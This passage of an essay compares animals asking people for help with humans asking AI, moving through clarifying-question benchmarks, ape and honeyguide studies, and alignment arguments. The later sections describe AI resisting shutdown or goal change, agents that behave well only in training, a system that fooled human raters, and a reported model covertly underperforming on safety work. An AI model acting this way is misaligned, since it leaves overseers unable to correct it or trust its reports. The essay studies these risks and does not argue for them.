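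Success also depended on what kind of information was missing. On the tasks with software tools, Opus 4.5 succeeded 92 per cent of the time without asking when the instructions left out background, such as which team "the team" was, though there seem to have been only about a dozen such tasks. When the instructions left out a rule or threshold, it succeeded 37 per cent of the time, and the chance to ask raised this to about 78 per cent. This makes sense, because an agent can often work out the background from its surroundings, while only the user knows which customers count as "top".

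Pu and colleagues sometimes replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" instead of deleting it. This could be especially hard for the agents, which often made a confident wrong guess when a missing detail might have led them to ask. An asker who uses a familiar word loosely may therefore be worse off than one who leaves it out.

Questions also take up the user's time. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 attempts when told that the user was sitting beside it waiting to answer, and 124 when told that the user was very busy. Being able to ask raised its average score for partial progress by about 26 points in the first case and 17 in the second. The extra questions therefore added about 9 points, which might or might not be worth the interruptions.

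Developers can train models to ask clarifying questions more often. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained this way, which asked before answering 85.6 per cent of vague instructions. Across both vague and complete instructions, it correctly chose whether to ask about 84 per cent of the time.

However, a real user may not know the answer, whereas the simulated user in *LHAW* always had the missing detail. *Asking What Matters* (2026), from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, looks at software tasks and treats a good question as one that a typical user could answer and whose answer would help with the task. Success often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew. The ants under the lawn could tell the gardener that the water came every evening, but they could not tell her anything useful about the water pressure.

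## What real animals ask of people

Many real animals get people to do things for them, and researchers have tested a few of these animals closely. Most of them want food they can't reach. The experiments are small, and some depend on one or two apes with an unusual upbringing. They are still worth describing in detail because they provide evidence of how much a real animal, such as a horse, understands, whereas an author can make an imaginary spider understand as much as the analogy requires.

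### Directing a search

Panzee was a chimpanzee at Georgia State University's Language Research Center. People had raised her from an early age, and she used lexigrams, keyboard symbols that stand for words. *Episodic Memory in Primates* (Schwartz and Evans, 2001) describes a 1999 study in which Charles Menzel tested what she could tell people about things they hadn't seen. An experimenter hid food or another object just outside her enclosure while she watched. Her caretakers didn't know what was hidden, where, or when, so they couldn't give her hints.

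Sometimes the caretakers did not arrive until 16 hours later. Panzee would get their attention, touch the lexigram for the hidden item and point towards it. She used that lexigram far more often while the item was outside than in a control period, and she was far more likely to seek help when an item was hidden. Schwartz and Evans are confident that she remembered what the item was. They are a little less sure that she remembered where it was, because she pointed only in its general direction.

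In *Chimpanzees modify intentional gestures to coordinate a search for hidden food* (2014), Roberts, Vick and colleagues analysed videos of similar searches by Panzee and a male called Sherman, with six trials each. Someone hid food under leaves, logs or soil in about 350 square metres of woodland that the chimpanzees could see but not enter. Then a keeper came out who had done the task before but did not know where the food was. The keeper walked in the direction the chimpanzee indicated, stopped, pointed a long stick one way and then another, and watched for a reaction.

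The keeper was pointing the wrong way in about three quarters of these exchanges, but still found the food in 11 of the 12 trials, on average within about three minutes. The twelfth search ended less than a metre from the food. Both chimpanzees bobbed and shook their hands more once the keeper was within four metres of the food. Panzee also corrected mistakes. She pointed more when the keeper's stick was off target, raised her hand when the keeper pointed too near, and lowered it when the keeper had the distance right or pointed too far. Her keeper covered more ground per second of gesturing than Sherman's did.

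Each of Panzee's adjustments went in the same direction in all six of her trials. If chance alone decided the direction each time, the probability of six the same way would be

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 0.031$$

which is just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. Six trials cannot give a lower figure on this test, so the pattern was as consistent as it could be, but it is still the pattern of one chimpanzee.

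Roberts and colleagues considered whether the keeper had succeeded simply by being good at reading the animals, so they ran six more trials with a keeper who was new to the task. That keeper found the food in five and was not noticeably slower, although six trials could easily fail to show a moderate difference. In earlier experiments, people had very rarely found hidden objects that the chimpanzees knew nothing about, so the information must have come from the chimpanzees. But the keeper drew out much of it by asking questions. Sherman seldom pointed and mostly let the keeper know when a guess was getting close, so without the guesses he would have had little to react to.

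The gardener in the last section also asked her ants questions, but she knew about sprinklers and the ants didn't. In the woodland, the chimpanzees asking for help knew where the food was, and the keeper could walk to the other side of the fence. The chimpanzees could also check the result, and they stopped gesturing as soon as the keeper found the food.

### Handing over the right tool

A helper that can see the problem may need to ask very little. Chimpanzees have also been the helpers in experiments, and these experiments separate working out what someone needs from being willing to provide it, which people often confuse.

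Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2009), in *Chimpanzees Help Each Other upon Request*, tested six pairs of chimpanzees in neighbouring transparent booths with a hole between them. Three pairs were a mother and her seven-year-old, and three were unrelated adult females. One chimpanzee in each pair needed a stick to pull in a container of juice, and the other needed a straw to drink from a container on the wall. In the main condition each had the tool the other needed, and in the comparison condition each already had the right one.

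The chimpanzees passed tools in 59 per cent of trials when each had the other's tool, and only once when each had its own. About three quarters of the 170 transfers followed a request, usually made by reaching an arm through the hole. Chimpanzees got the tool in 82 per cent of trials when they asked and 23 per cent when they didn't. This probably exaggerates the effect of asking, because the chimpanzees chose when to ask and may have asked generous partners more often. Mothers and offspring, for example, asked more and gave more than the unrelated females.

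Chimpanzees rarely helped just because they saw that a partner had a problem. In 47 trials, a chimpanzee with the stick watched its partner reach for the juice without one, but offered the stick unasked in only seven. The helpers didn't seem to be waiting for a favour in return. In a second experiment, only one member of each mother-and-offspring pair needed help over 24 consecutive trials, and the other still handed over the tool about 90 per cent of the time.

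Each helper in these trials had only one tool to give, so the results don't show that it knew which tool its partner needed. *Individual Goffin´s cockatoos (Cacatua goffiniana) show flexible targeted helping* describes a follow-up that does show this. One chimpanzee had a stick, a straw and five useless objects, and its partner needed either the stick or the straw to get juice. The helpers passed a useful tool more often than chance would predict, and they did better when they could see into the partner's booth. Reaching an arm through a hole doesn't show which tool is needed, but the helper could apparently work that out by looking at the task.

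It is less clear why asking makes a chimpanzee hand something over. *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos* lists three explanations that researchers have offered. The request may clarify the partner's goal, merely draw attention to the task, or be a nuisance that the helper wants to stop. The nuisance explanation is quite plausible for some of the Kyoto pairs, where requests included screaming and beating on the panel. Among the unrelated females, the lower-ranking one gave up her tool in half of the trials and the higher-ranking one in only a sixth. The follow-up doesn't rule this explanation out either, since a chimpanzee that wants the requests to stop would also have reason to choose the right tool.

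Other groups of chimpanzees have been less helpful. In *Does Sympathy Motivate Prosocial Behaviour in Great Apes?*, chimpanzees did not help their partners, although orangutans did pass sticks when a partner needed one. The chimpanzees may not have helped because their partners kept changing, with no chance of repeated dealings with any of them. If so, they could have understood that a partner needed help and still not wanted to give it.

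### Pointing for a partner who doesn't know

Panzee's helpers never knew where the food was, so we can't tell from her searches whether she would have made the same effort for someone who already knew. Townrow and Krupenye (2025) tested this with three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco, in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*.

Each bonobo sat across a table from a human partner, with three upturned cups between them. A second person hid food under one cup while the bonobo watched. A barrier between the partner and the cups was either solid or had a window. The second person then took the barrier away, and for ten seconds the partner looked over the cups and wondered aloud where the food was. He did this whether or not he had seen the hiding, so his behaviour didn't reveal whether he knew where the food was. Each bonobo had 24 trials with a partner who had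 seen the hiding and 24 with one who hadn't.

The bonobos pointed more often, and sooner, for the partner who hadn't seen where the food was hidden. The odds of pointing were about three and a half times as high, so a bonobo that pointed in half of the trials with a knowing partner would point in about 78 per cent of those with an ignorant one. The bonobos usually pointed to the right cup. Townrow and Krupenye also checked, with only one bonobo, Nyota, that pointing was more than an attempt to reach the food. Nyota pointed more when an ignorant partner was present than when nobody was. Catherine Crockford, who has studied warning calls in wild chimpanzees, was cautious about the numbers, telling Michigan Public (2025) that the main effect held for "at least two of three bonobos".

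The obvious reading is that the bonobos understood what their partner didn't know. Two published replies dispute this, for different reasons.

Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, thinks the bonobos could have learned when pointing helps them get food. Before the test, each had at least 48 practice trials in which the partner watched the food being hidden and then produced it whether or not the bonobo pointed. The test trials with a window looked much like practice, so the bonobos may have continued not to point. With the solid barrier, a bonobo that did nothing got the food only about one time in three, because the partner had to guess among three cups. That would give a bonobo a good reason to point even if it had no idea what other people know.

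Townrow and Krupenye found no sign that the bonobos were learning during the experiment. This counts against some versions of Tauzin's explanation, but a habit the bonobos had already formed over years of dealing with people would not show up as learning. Tauzin also thinks the practice trials spoil the test, because a test of understanding should be new to the animal. Townrow and Krupenye think an ape needs them to find out that this person will help if he can. In most experiments on pointing, the person already knows where the food is, and all that matters is whether the ape points clearly.

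Tauzin had earlier tested apes without such practice, in *Context-sensitive adjustment of pointing in great apes*. The apes were used to pointing through a hole in front of the food. When the food they preferred was not in front of a hole, they bent their hands towards it or pointed from behind the clear panel in 39 per cent of trials, compared with only 5 per cent for the food they liked less. They were quite inventive about showing which item they wanted, but they did not adapt their pointing to what the person knew, whereas human infants did in a similar test.

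Royka and Santos (2025) make a simpler objection in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*. They imagine that a witch has chained you up in a dungeon and left the key outside the window. If a stranger walked past, you would bang on the window and point at the key without having any view about what the stranger knew. The bonobos could have been in the same state behind the solid barrier, with no expectation about what their partner would do. As evidence that apes understand ignorance, Royka and Santos want to see them use it to predict what someone will do. For example, a bonobo might be surprised when an ignorant person goes straight to the right one of 50 hiding places.

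In *Reply to Royka and Santos*, Townrow and Krupenye agree that their experiment with three bonobos can't rule this out on its own. They still prefer their own reading, partly because other experiments suggest that apes can keep track of somebody's false beliefs. That preference is reasonable, but it depends on those other experiments.

### Does it matter if pointing is a habit?

A hungry bonobo at that table may understand what its partner missed, or it may only have learned to point after seeing a solid barrier. Either way, the partner gets the information when he needs it, and the bonobo gets the food. The two kinds of bonobo would behave differently if the partner became ignorant in some new way, perhaps by falling asleep while the second person hid the food. A bonobo that understood what the sleeper had missed would point straight away, while one that had only learned to respond to barriers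 would have no reason to point more.

Apes' pointing seems tied to the circumstances in which they learned it. In 1994, when many researchers thought that only humans could point, the psychologist Dave Leavens saw a captive chimpanzee called Clint point to a grape outside his enclosure. The University of Sussex's *Chimpanzees*, a page about this research, explains that apes develop pointing when their environment requires it. A cage creates that need because food can be out of the ape's reach but within a person's.

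The habit of pointing doesn't always carry over to new uses. *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents* describes an attempt to teach bonobos, including the three from the experiment with the cups, to point at whichever person a photograph showed. Kanzi learned to do this. Nyota didn't start pointing at people in three sessions. Teco sometimes did, but after 11 sessions had improved little at choosing the right person. Nyota and Teco may not have understood the photographs, or may not have seen why anyone would point at a person. Apes also seem to be poor at using other apes' pointing. In *When apes point the finger*, bonobos, chimpanzees and orangutans ignored pointing by an ape they were competing with, although apes can use similar information when nobody is trying to communicate it.

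Animals trained to ask for help can still be sensitive to the helper, though. In *To Beg, or Not to Beg?*, Maille, Engelhart and colleagues (2012) worked with red-capped mangabeys, a kind of monkey, that people had trained to stretch out an arm for food. The monkeys begged more, and faster, when the person's head and body faced them, so they took some account of whether the person was likely to see the gesture.

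### Horses that look to people

Horses can turn each ear separately. In *Could the Visual Differential Attention Be a Referential Gesture?*, Alterisio, Baragli and colleagues (2018) gave horses an "impossible task", in which an animal tries to get food it cannot reach. They recorded whether a horse turned both ears to the same thing, or one to the people nearby and the other to the apparatus. When the food was out of reach, the split position was the most common. The researchers suggest it may be a gesture that directs a person's attention to the problem.

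The position of a horse's ears is weak evidence of a request, since the horse might keep one ear on each simply because it can't tell where the food will come from. Trying to get the attention of a person who wasn't helping would be stronger evidence, and another experiment comes closer to that. Ringhofer and Yamamoto tested eight horses with food out of their reach, according to *A systematic review on the effect of individual characteristics and management practices*. When the horses knew where the food was and their keepers didn't, they looked at and touched the keepers more. But the horses had already seen keepers share any food they found, so Tauzin's objection to the bonobo experiment probably applies here too.

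Lesimple, Sankey and colleagues (2012), in *Do Horses Expect Humans to Solve Their Problems?*, found that horses that took more interest in people were worse at learning to open a chest, although the horses investigated it eagerly. Lesimple and colleagues suspect that animals that depend on people become less able to manage alone. But the same correlation would appear if horses that were bad at opening chests learned to look to people for help.

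### The honeyguide's bargain

All of these animals live with people, who feed them every day. But the greater honeyguide is a wild African bird that eats insects and beeswax and gets people to open bees' nests. Unlike dogs, it has not been bred to be helpful.

Honey-hunters often start a hunt by calling, shouting, whistling or banging their tools against trees, as *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* describes. A honeyguide that hears them comes closer, makes a chattering call and flies toward a bees' nest. The people follow it, subdue the bees with smoke, open the nest with an axe and take the honey. The bird then eats the wax they leave behind. Researchers have confirmed only one of Africa's 17 honeyguide species as a partner of humans, and the partnership may be hundreds of thousands of years old.

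The honeyguide knows where the nests are, and the people have fire and axes. This is close to the trade Grace imagined between people and talking ants, except that the honeyguide needs only one kind of call and a direction of flight. It doesn't have to explain smoke or axes. It doesn't have to ask for the wax either, because people have to open the nest to get the honey, and that exposes the wax.

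Young honeyguides can't learn to guide by following their parents, because they hatch in the nests of other species and never meet them. The tendency to guide is probably at least partly inherited. The human side is a custom that people learn from one another. A honeyguide might inherit a general interest in noisy humans, but if it responds best to the call that local hunters use, it must have learned that from experience.

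The exchange sometimes fails. *To Bees or Not to Bees* notes that people may not harvest the nest or may leave the bird nothing, and that a honeyguide may stop guiding before it reaches anything. Published accounts from 14 African honey-hunting cultures also describe the bird leading people to some other animal, such as a lion, an elephant or a large venomous snake. The study concludes that the birds are probably not punishing anybody. The people are far more capable than the bird in nearly every way, but they have to trust it because they can't tell where they are going until they get there.

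Honeyguides depend on people's desire for honey, which the birds did not create. Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues (2025), in *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini*, interviewed 83 honey-hunters and beekeepers and found that the practice is still common there, mostly as a pastime for boys who herd cattle. If the boys came to prefer another pastime, calling to them would no longer help the birds, who would be no better off than the parody's mice if people learned to store grain properly. The captive apes also depended on motives they hadn't created. Panzee's keepers went into the woods because they were running an experiment, and the bonobos' partner had instructions to reveal the food whenever he knew where it was.

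### Places, objects, wants and methods

The signals differ in what they specify, and each leaves the person with something to work out.

| Animal | What it signals | What the person has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Panzee | Which food, and where | How to get to it |
| Bonobo with three cups | Which cup | That it wants the food underneath |
| Greater honeyguide | The direction of a nest | How to deal with the bees |
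| Horse with food out of reach | Perhaps that the food and the person both matter | What is wrong, and whether this is a request at all |

Animals usually indicate a place or an object and leave people to infer what they want. The bonobo indicates a cup and relies on its partner to know that bonobos like food. This works because wanting food is so ordinary. If a chimpanzee pointed at a tree, a person might have to guess whether it wanted the fruit, the shade or a snake removed.

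None of these animals tells the person how to do the job. Panzee comes closest when she corrects the keeper's direction and distance, in effect telling the keeper how to search. This was a good request because she knew the way and the keeper didn't. The spider that asked for a thicker web also specified a method, but it knew less about catching flies than the person it asked. So the experiments give some support for specifying a method when the asker has better information. They offer little evidence about an asker that knows less than its helper about everything, as in most of the thought experiments.

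We also learn little from these experiments about requests for results that the asker can't recognise. A bonobo knows at once whether it has got the grape, and a honeyguide knows whether there is wax. No animal in these experiments asked for anything like a vaccine or an orchard, and it is hard to see how a researcher would recognise such a request.

The nearest thing to an exception is Panbanisha, a bonobo who had learned to use lexigrams. Her story needs some caution because it comes from a small pilot study of memory that Sue Savage-Rumbaugh described privately to Schwartz and Evans. Panbanisha once asked a research assistant to take Coke to one of her favourite spots and juice to another, an errand too complicated to convey by pointing. Another time she asked a different assistant to make a "gorilla balloon" video, which was a fairly ambitious request for an outcome. When people asked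 her the next day what had been on the video, she correctly chose the gorilla but then wrongly chose sparklers.

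## Ants and chimpanzees that make their own helper

Honeyguides use people's taste for honey but had no part in creating it. The spider, ants and chimpanzees in the thought experiments likewise have no say in what humans want, whereas people who build an AI can try to choose what it will want. This difference is probably the strongest objection to the analogies. It is easiest to test on stories and real cases in which a weaker party makes the stronger one, or at least shapes its motives.

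### The ants' robot

In *Friendly AI*, an excerpt from his book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) asks the reader to imagine being a robot that ants have built. The robot shares the ants' goals, helps them build bigger and better anthills, and improves itself until it understands as much as you do now. Tegmark asks whether you would then spend the rest of your days improving anthills or develop interests that no ant could comprehend. You might also find a way around the urge to protect ants that they had given you. He suspects that a superintelligence could find human goals as dull as you would find the ants' goals.

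He says the makers of an AI have to get it to learn their goals, adopt them and keep them. To learn them, it has to work out why people act as they do. Suppose an AI watches a firefighter run into a burning building and save a baby. The firefighter may value the baby's life above her own comfort, but from this scene alone the AI can't rule out that she was cold or wanted the exercise. Watching more people would help it see that those explanations are unlikely. Language models have since learned a lot about people's reasons from human writing, so learning people's goals is probably easier for them than adopting or keeping those goals.

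Knowing what someone wants doesn't make you want it too. As Tegmark points out, you can know what your least favourite politicians want without sharing their goals. He also worries that people may have little time to give an AI their goals. While an AI is weak, its makers can replace its goals, but it isn't clever enough to understand the ones they would like to give it. Once it is much smarter than they are, it may understand their goals perfectly but refuse to let them change its own. Children spend years between these two stages, but Tegmark thinks an AI might pass from one to the other in days or hours.

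A rough formula shows what this depends on. Suppose an AI begins to understand its makers' goals at capability *L* and becomes able to resist them at capability *U*. If its capability doubles in every period of length *d*, the makers have a time

$$T = d \log_2 \frac{U}{L}$$

in which to act. If *U* is eight times *L*, that is three doublings, which take three years at one a year and a single day at one every eight hours. Nobody has a reliable scale for *L* and *U*, but the time has turned out to be much longer than days so far. Barnett found GPT-4 good at working out what he wanted in 2023, and developers can still retrain or withdraw their models more than three years later. Retraining may not give a model exactly the goals they intend, but they have at least had time for many attempts.

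Makers could gain more time by building a corrigible AI, one that doesn't mind when people switch it off and change its goals. Good intentions alone would not make an AI corrigible. Tegmark describes a robot in a computer game whose only goal is to save sheep from a wolf. Like Russell's coffee robot, it has a reason to keep itself running, and it also has a reason to pick up a gun. A robot devoted to anthills might not let the ants rebuild it, because the rebuilt robot might care less about anthills.

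The same reasoning suggests that an AI would try to keep whatever goals it had, an argument Tegmark traces to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. You would presumably refuse a brain implant that raised your IQ but made you want to kill your family, and an AI would likewise judge any change to itself by its present goals. Tegmark doubts that this guarantees its goals would stay the same. Children who love Teletubbies usually lose interest as they grow up, and an AI meant to get souls into heaven might discover that souls don't exist, much like the ghosts in Conitzer's example. Tegmark's main example is contraception: people understand that their genes predispose them to reproduce, and many choose not to.

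But contraception is better evidence about adopting goals than about keeping them. Most people who use it never wanted to spread their genes, so they haven't given up that goal. They wanted things like sex and affection, which used to lead to children, and they still want them. This is a warning about how training can go wrong, but it is little evidence of whether an AI would drop a goal it really had.

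The ant story has a related weakness. Tegmark asks what *you* would do as the robot, which leads readers to imagine a robot with human boredom and curiosity. A robot that wanted only better anthills would have no reason to find them dull. But the ants might also have given it other wants. Carlsmith mentions the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where finishing a level takes so many correct steps that it helps to reward an AI directly for finding things it couldn't predict. Ants that wanted a robot to learn quickly about soil might reward curiosity too, and the robot might later become more curious about the stars.

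### If chimpanzees could build a human

Chimpanzees now depend on people for their survival, and some writers conclude that chimpanzees should have been careful about building humans if they had had the choice. Carlsmith reports this argument but qualifies it by noting that people will control much of the process that produces AI, though he calls whether their control will be adequate "a substantially further question".

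Suppose the chimpanzees had been in charge and had trained humans by rewarding anyone who brought them bananas. Some of these people might care about chimpanzees, some might want the reward, and others might enjoy picking fruit. They would all do equally well in training, so the chimpanzees would learn who had which motive only when something changed, perhaps when the land under the banana trees became worth more as a car park.

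Carlsmith gives an example of the same problem in AI. A developer trains a system to reach the exit of a maze, and in every training maze a green arrow marks the exit. The system may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits. If there are 10,000 training mazes, a system that seeks exits and one that seeks arrows can both solve all of them, so the training favours neither. But if the developer moves the arrow away from the exit in 100 of the mazes, the system that seeks arrows will fail up to 100 times, and training can start to correct it. Makers who control the training can do this easily if they realise that the system might be following the arrow.

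A system could also understand exactly what its makers meant and still not care. Carlsmith imagines AI agents that people train to get bananas in a world where this requires understanding humans. The agents might come to understand what people mean by good behaviour better than people do. They might still want only bananas, though they would behave well whenever that earned them some.

Such an agent would be hard to recognise in training, because it would have every reason to behave well there. Carlsmith suggests that developers might look for unusual situations in which a bad motive would show, or learn to read an AI's objectives from its internal states. The chimpanzees in this story could try the first method on people, but they could not use the second.

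### Genes and the older parts of the brain

The most discussed real case is natural selection, which has no intelligence but has shaped the motives of very intelligent animals, mostly by giving them wants that tended to lead to offspring. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, points out that people evolved a desire for sex rather than for donating sperm or eggs, though donating would spread their genes much more efficiently. They also evolved a liking for sweet food, which helped keep them from starving, but they can now satisfy it with diet drinks.

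Older parts of the brain have a similar influence within a single life. When a dark shape grows larger above a mouse, as an approaching hawk would, a midbrain region called the superior colliculus triggers an escape. This doesn't require identifying the shape as a hawk. Hunger influences people in much the same way. A person on a diet can refuse food but can't simply decide not to be hungry, and may spend much of the day planning dinner.

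So a simple system can have a lasting effect on a much cleverer one if it controls a feeling that the cleverer one can't switch off. Its influence weakens when people find another way to satisfy the feeling, as they do with diet drinks, or learn to suppress it, as they do with drugs that reduce appetite. A superintelligence that could change its own code would presumably be better at both than people are.

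Selection also leaves some harmful behavior uncorrected. The computer scientists Ackley and Littman evolved simple software agents in a world where trees hid them from predators. According to Carlsmith, the agents grew so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave them. Selection didn't correct this because starving at that age didn't affect how many offspring they had.

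*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* is more optimistic. It argues that human intelligence has been an enormous success by natural selection's only measure, the spread of genes. If intelligent brains often ruined the genes that built them, we would expect to find traces of intelligent dinosaurs that suddenly died out, or ruins of cities built by elephants.

The missing ruins are weak evidence, because perhaps no earlier species became clever enough to build a city. The human population is better evidence. There are more than eight billion people, and most are descended from parents who had at least some of the desires that help genes spread. But reliable contraception has existed for only a few generations, and in many countries people now have too few children to replace themselves. The genes' success may have depended partly on people having few reliable ways, until recently,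 to act on their urges without having children.

AI training differs from natural selection in ways that mostly favour developers. They can choose which examples an AI learns from and what to reward in each one. Natural selection could only shape the brain's reward system and leave each person to learn from whatever happened to them. It could not intervene when someone bought a diet drink, for example. But natural selection had hundreds of millions of years, and a great many animals died because their brains rewarded the wrong things. People may not be able to recover from many failures with a superintelligence.

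### What breeders did to dogs

Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better analogy for AI training than natural selection, because people can shape training deliberately. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he imagines that humans had been bred to be friendly and to accept correction, and thinks they would quite likely have these traits across the whole present range of human behaviour. He also thinks that if the smartest of these friendly people kept running the breeding programme carefully, it might not break down until human abilities were far beyond today's.

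Dogs provide some support for this. Breeders turned wolves into animals that will fetch a dead bird without eating it and drive sheep without killing them. A border collie doesn't have to know that the farmer sells wool, because it likes herding for its own sake. That liking also leads some collies to round up children or chase cars, which farmers don't want. The collie is a more encouraging case than contraception, because its owner can usually see the problem and keep the dog away from the road.

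Breeding affects more than the traits that breeders have in mind. People bred pugs for flat faces, and many pugs have trouble breathing as a result. A tiger's orange coat is easy for people to see, but the deer that tigers hunt have trouble telling orange from green, so natural selection put little pressure on tigers to be any other colour. An AI could likewise have strange features that none of its makers' tests would detect. It might well have more of them than a dog does, because dog breeders start with an ordinary mammal and AI makers don't.

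Developers have much finer control than breeders, though. They can give an AI billions of examples of what they want, and they have trained AIs to use English, which no breeder has achieved with dogs. There is also some evidence that training tends to find fairly simple solutions that fit the examples, so an AI may have fewer hidden oddities than the number of possible ones suggests. This is reassuring only if the intended motive is simple. In the maze, "go to the arrow" is at least as simple as the intended motive, "go to the exit".

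The biggest problem with comparing dog breeding to the ant and chimpanzee analogies is that a dog breeder is smarter than the dog. An ant trying to breed friendlier humans could only select for traits it can notice, such as how much sugar they spill, so it would probably end up with messy humans. Christiano's version partly avoids this because each generation of friendly people supervises people only a little more capable than themselves. It works as long as each generation can recognise friendliness in the next.

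Raising an animal gives people less influence over its motives than breeding it does. *ABC Color's ¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre (2026)* begins with the question of whether AI is like a tiger cub kept at home that will eventually eat its owners, followed by the question of whether AI should be something like a mother who looks after a helpless baby.

### The mother and her baby

At a conference in August 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called a mother and her baby the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. According to Fortune (2025), he expects smart AI agents to develop the goals of staying alive and getting more control. He therefore thinks developers should make AI care about people instead of trying to dominate it.

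A baby is even worse at asking for help than the dog with ear mites. It can't show where it hurts, and it may cry much the same way when it's hungry, cold or wet. Its requests usually succeed because the mother wants to help, knows a lot about babies, and can try one remedy after another until the crying stops. But like the chimpanzee, the baby can't understand what a vaccination is for.

However, evolution and her own upbringing gave the mother most of her concern for the baby before it could cry. Crying draws on this concern but can't create it, and a baby whose parents neglect it has no way to make them care. So the comparison shows what an AI's makers might want from it, but not how to get it. Entrepreneur reports that Hinton admitted he didn't know how to give an AI maternal instincts, although he thought it vital for researchers to work on it. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity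 could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he was still describing AI agents as mainly concerned "to achieve whatever goal you give them".

It is also debatable whether a baby controls its mother. She decides when it bathes and goes to bed, and overrules it whenever she thinks she knows better. In Conitzer's strict sense she is looking after the baby, which is different from being aligned with it. TechCentral.ie quotes Hinton as wanting "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", because people can fire an assistant but can't fire their mother. Being unable to fire an AI is comforting if it really cares about people, but something to fear if it doesn't.

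Even an AI that cared about people might resist correction. A loving mother would not let her baby switch her off, because nobody would then feed it. Tegmark similarly argues that a superintelligence whose only goal was to minimise harm to humanity would defend itself against shutdown, because it would expect people to harm each other more without it. A human mother gives up her authority as her child grows, but people would presumably stay dependent on the AI.

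TechCentral.ie also objects that the metaphor is sexist, partly because it treats care as feminine. The objection seems fair, but the argument would work just as well with a father.

Hinton was initially confident that an AI would keep its concern for people. *Futurism's Mommy Issues* quotes him as saying that most AI mothers wouldn't want to get rid of the instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die. This is the brain implant argument again, and it is fairly persuasive for an AI that already has the instinct. But at the Starmus festival in Tenerife in October 2026, he questioned whether a protective drive could last in systems that can change their own code, according to *EconoTimes' 2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People (2026)*. An AI might, for example, accidentally weaken the drive while trying to make itself more efficient.

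### Would an AI care about its forerunners?

*Are We Their Chimps?*, an online essay that cites Hinton's comparison, suggests that an AI could come to care about people as it learns. With enough intelligence and a very broad knowledge of the world, it would see humans as its forerunners and identify with them, somewhat as people identify with chimpanzees. Shared memories would strengthen the bond. The writer also expects intelligent systems to try to preserve themselves, so an AI that identified with people would try to preserve them too. The writer adds that aligning AI this way would still take a lot of human effort and ingenuity.

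The first reply pointed out that chimps don't have a lot of rights. The writer responded with the example of Jane Goodall, the primatologist who spent decades working for chimpanzees. Another participant doubted that intelligence had made Goodall care, since top mathematicians don't consistently become conservationists. The writer then argued that people have limited attention and must choose what to care about, while a superintelligence would have enough attention to care about much more.

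More attention would help an AI that already had some concern for people, but it would not create that concern or settle what happens when people are in the way. One commenter observed that humans would happily trade away chimpanzees' well-being, numbers and freedom for things they care about more. Someone building a road through a forest may know chimpanzees live there and be fond of them, and still want the road.

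The commenter also pointed out that people will build a superintelligence, whereas humans "developed from chimps". Humans and chimpanzees actually descend from a common ancestor, but the difference between being built and evolving could still favour either side of the argument. People can try to give an AI affection for them, whereas chimpanzees could not make humans care about chimpanzees. But people could also build an AI that has far less in common with them than humans have with chimpanzees.

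Someone else compared people to the gods of today's language models, and said that humanity's gods haven't had much success getting people to do what they want. A participant in the discussion said that if they found proof of a creator, they would declare Him incompetent and try to replace Him with something better for themselves and humanity. Tegmark feared much the same attitude in the ants' robot. Many religious people feel differently about their creator, so knowing who made you doesn't seem to determine how you will treat them.

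Another objection was that people identify with each other and still may not act together to preserve humanity. The writer replied by assuming a stronger bond, like the one between a mother and her child. Some mothers kill their children, which the writer explained by saying that such a mother either wasn't acting with full agency or wasn't taking proper account of the child's life. This makes the theory hard to refute, because it implies that any AI that harmed people hadn't identified with them in the right way. It also leaves developers unable to tell in advance whether an AI has formed the right kind of bond.

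### Training is also a way of asking

Like dog breeders, AI developers can choose what to reward and can correct an individual that goes wrong, but they can't count on having a breeder's advantage of understanding more than the individual they shape.

| Who or what shapes the motives | Can it choose what to reward? | Can it correct an individual? | Does it understand more than what it shapes? |
|---|---|---|---|
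| Natural selection | No | No | No |
| Dog breeders | Yes | Yes, by training the dog | Yes |
| A baby | Only by crying or calming down | A little | No |
| AI developers | Yes | Yes, by retraining | In fewer and fewer subjects |

Carlsmith's main objection to the gorilla argument is that humans control an AI's training. The analogies about asking for help already assume a willing helper, so for them the ability to shape motives matters mainly because makers can train an AI in how to handle requests. The *CLEAT* agent learned to ask about vague instructions, and a developer might also teach an AI to avoid large side effects or to stop when somebody objects. The spider had to hope that the gardener would do these things without being told.

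But rewarding an AI is also a way of asking for something, and the reward is a proxy. Carlsmith explains that people's ratings of an AI match the behaviour they want fairly well while they can monitor and understand what it does, but less well once it becomes too sophisticated for them to follow or can deceive them. In one experiment, people rated a system on how well it grasped an object, and it learned to place its hand so that it only appeared to them to be grasping the object. The humans who farmed anteaters for the ants were also doing what their makers had given them a reason to do.

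In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had underperformed on some work without disclosing it. People who control an AI's training still need to check what it does, and the ants were weakest at checking.

Suppose the ants could train their humans and rewarded them whenever fewer dead ants lay around the hill. Some humans would cure the fungus, while others would carry away the bodies at night. Ants that saw only a clean hill would reward both. If they could follow some of the humans after dark, or count the living ants as well as the dead ones, they could begin to reward only the cure. The ants would do best to start this training while the humans were still simple enough for the ants to catch them hiding bodies. The training would keep working only if the humans kept the same motives after they had learned to hide the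 bodies better.

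## Mathematicians ask AI for proofs

The ants in the last section had to follow their humans after dark to find out whether the humans were curing the fungus or hiding the bodies. Mathematicians who ask an AI for a proof are in a much better position because they can state exactly what they want, leave the method to the AI, and have an ordinary computer program check the result, even if none of them can follow the proof.

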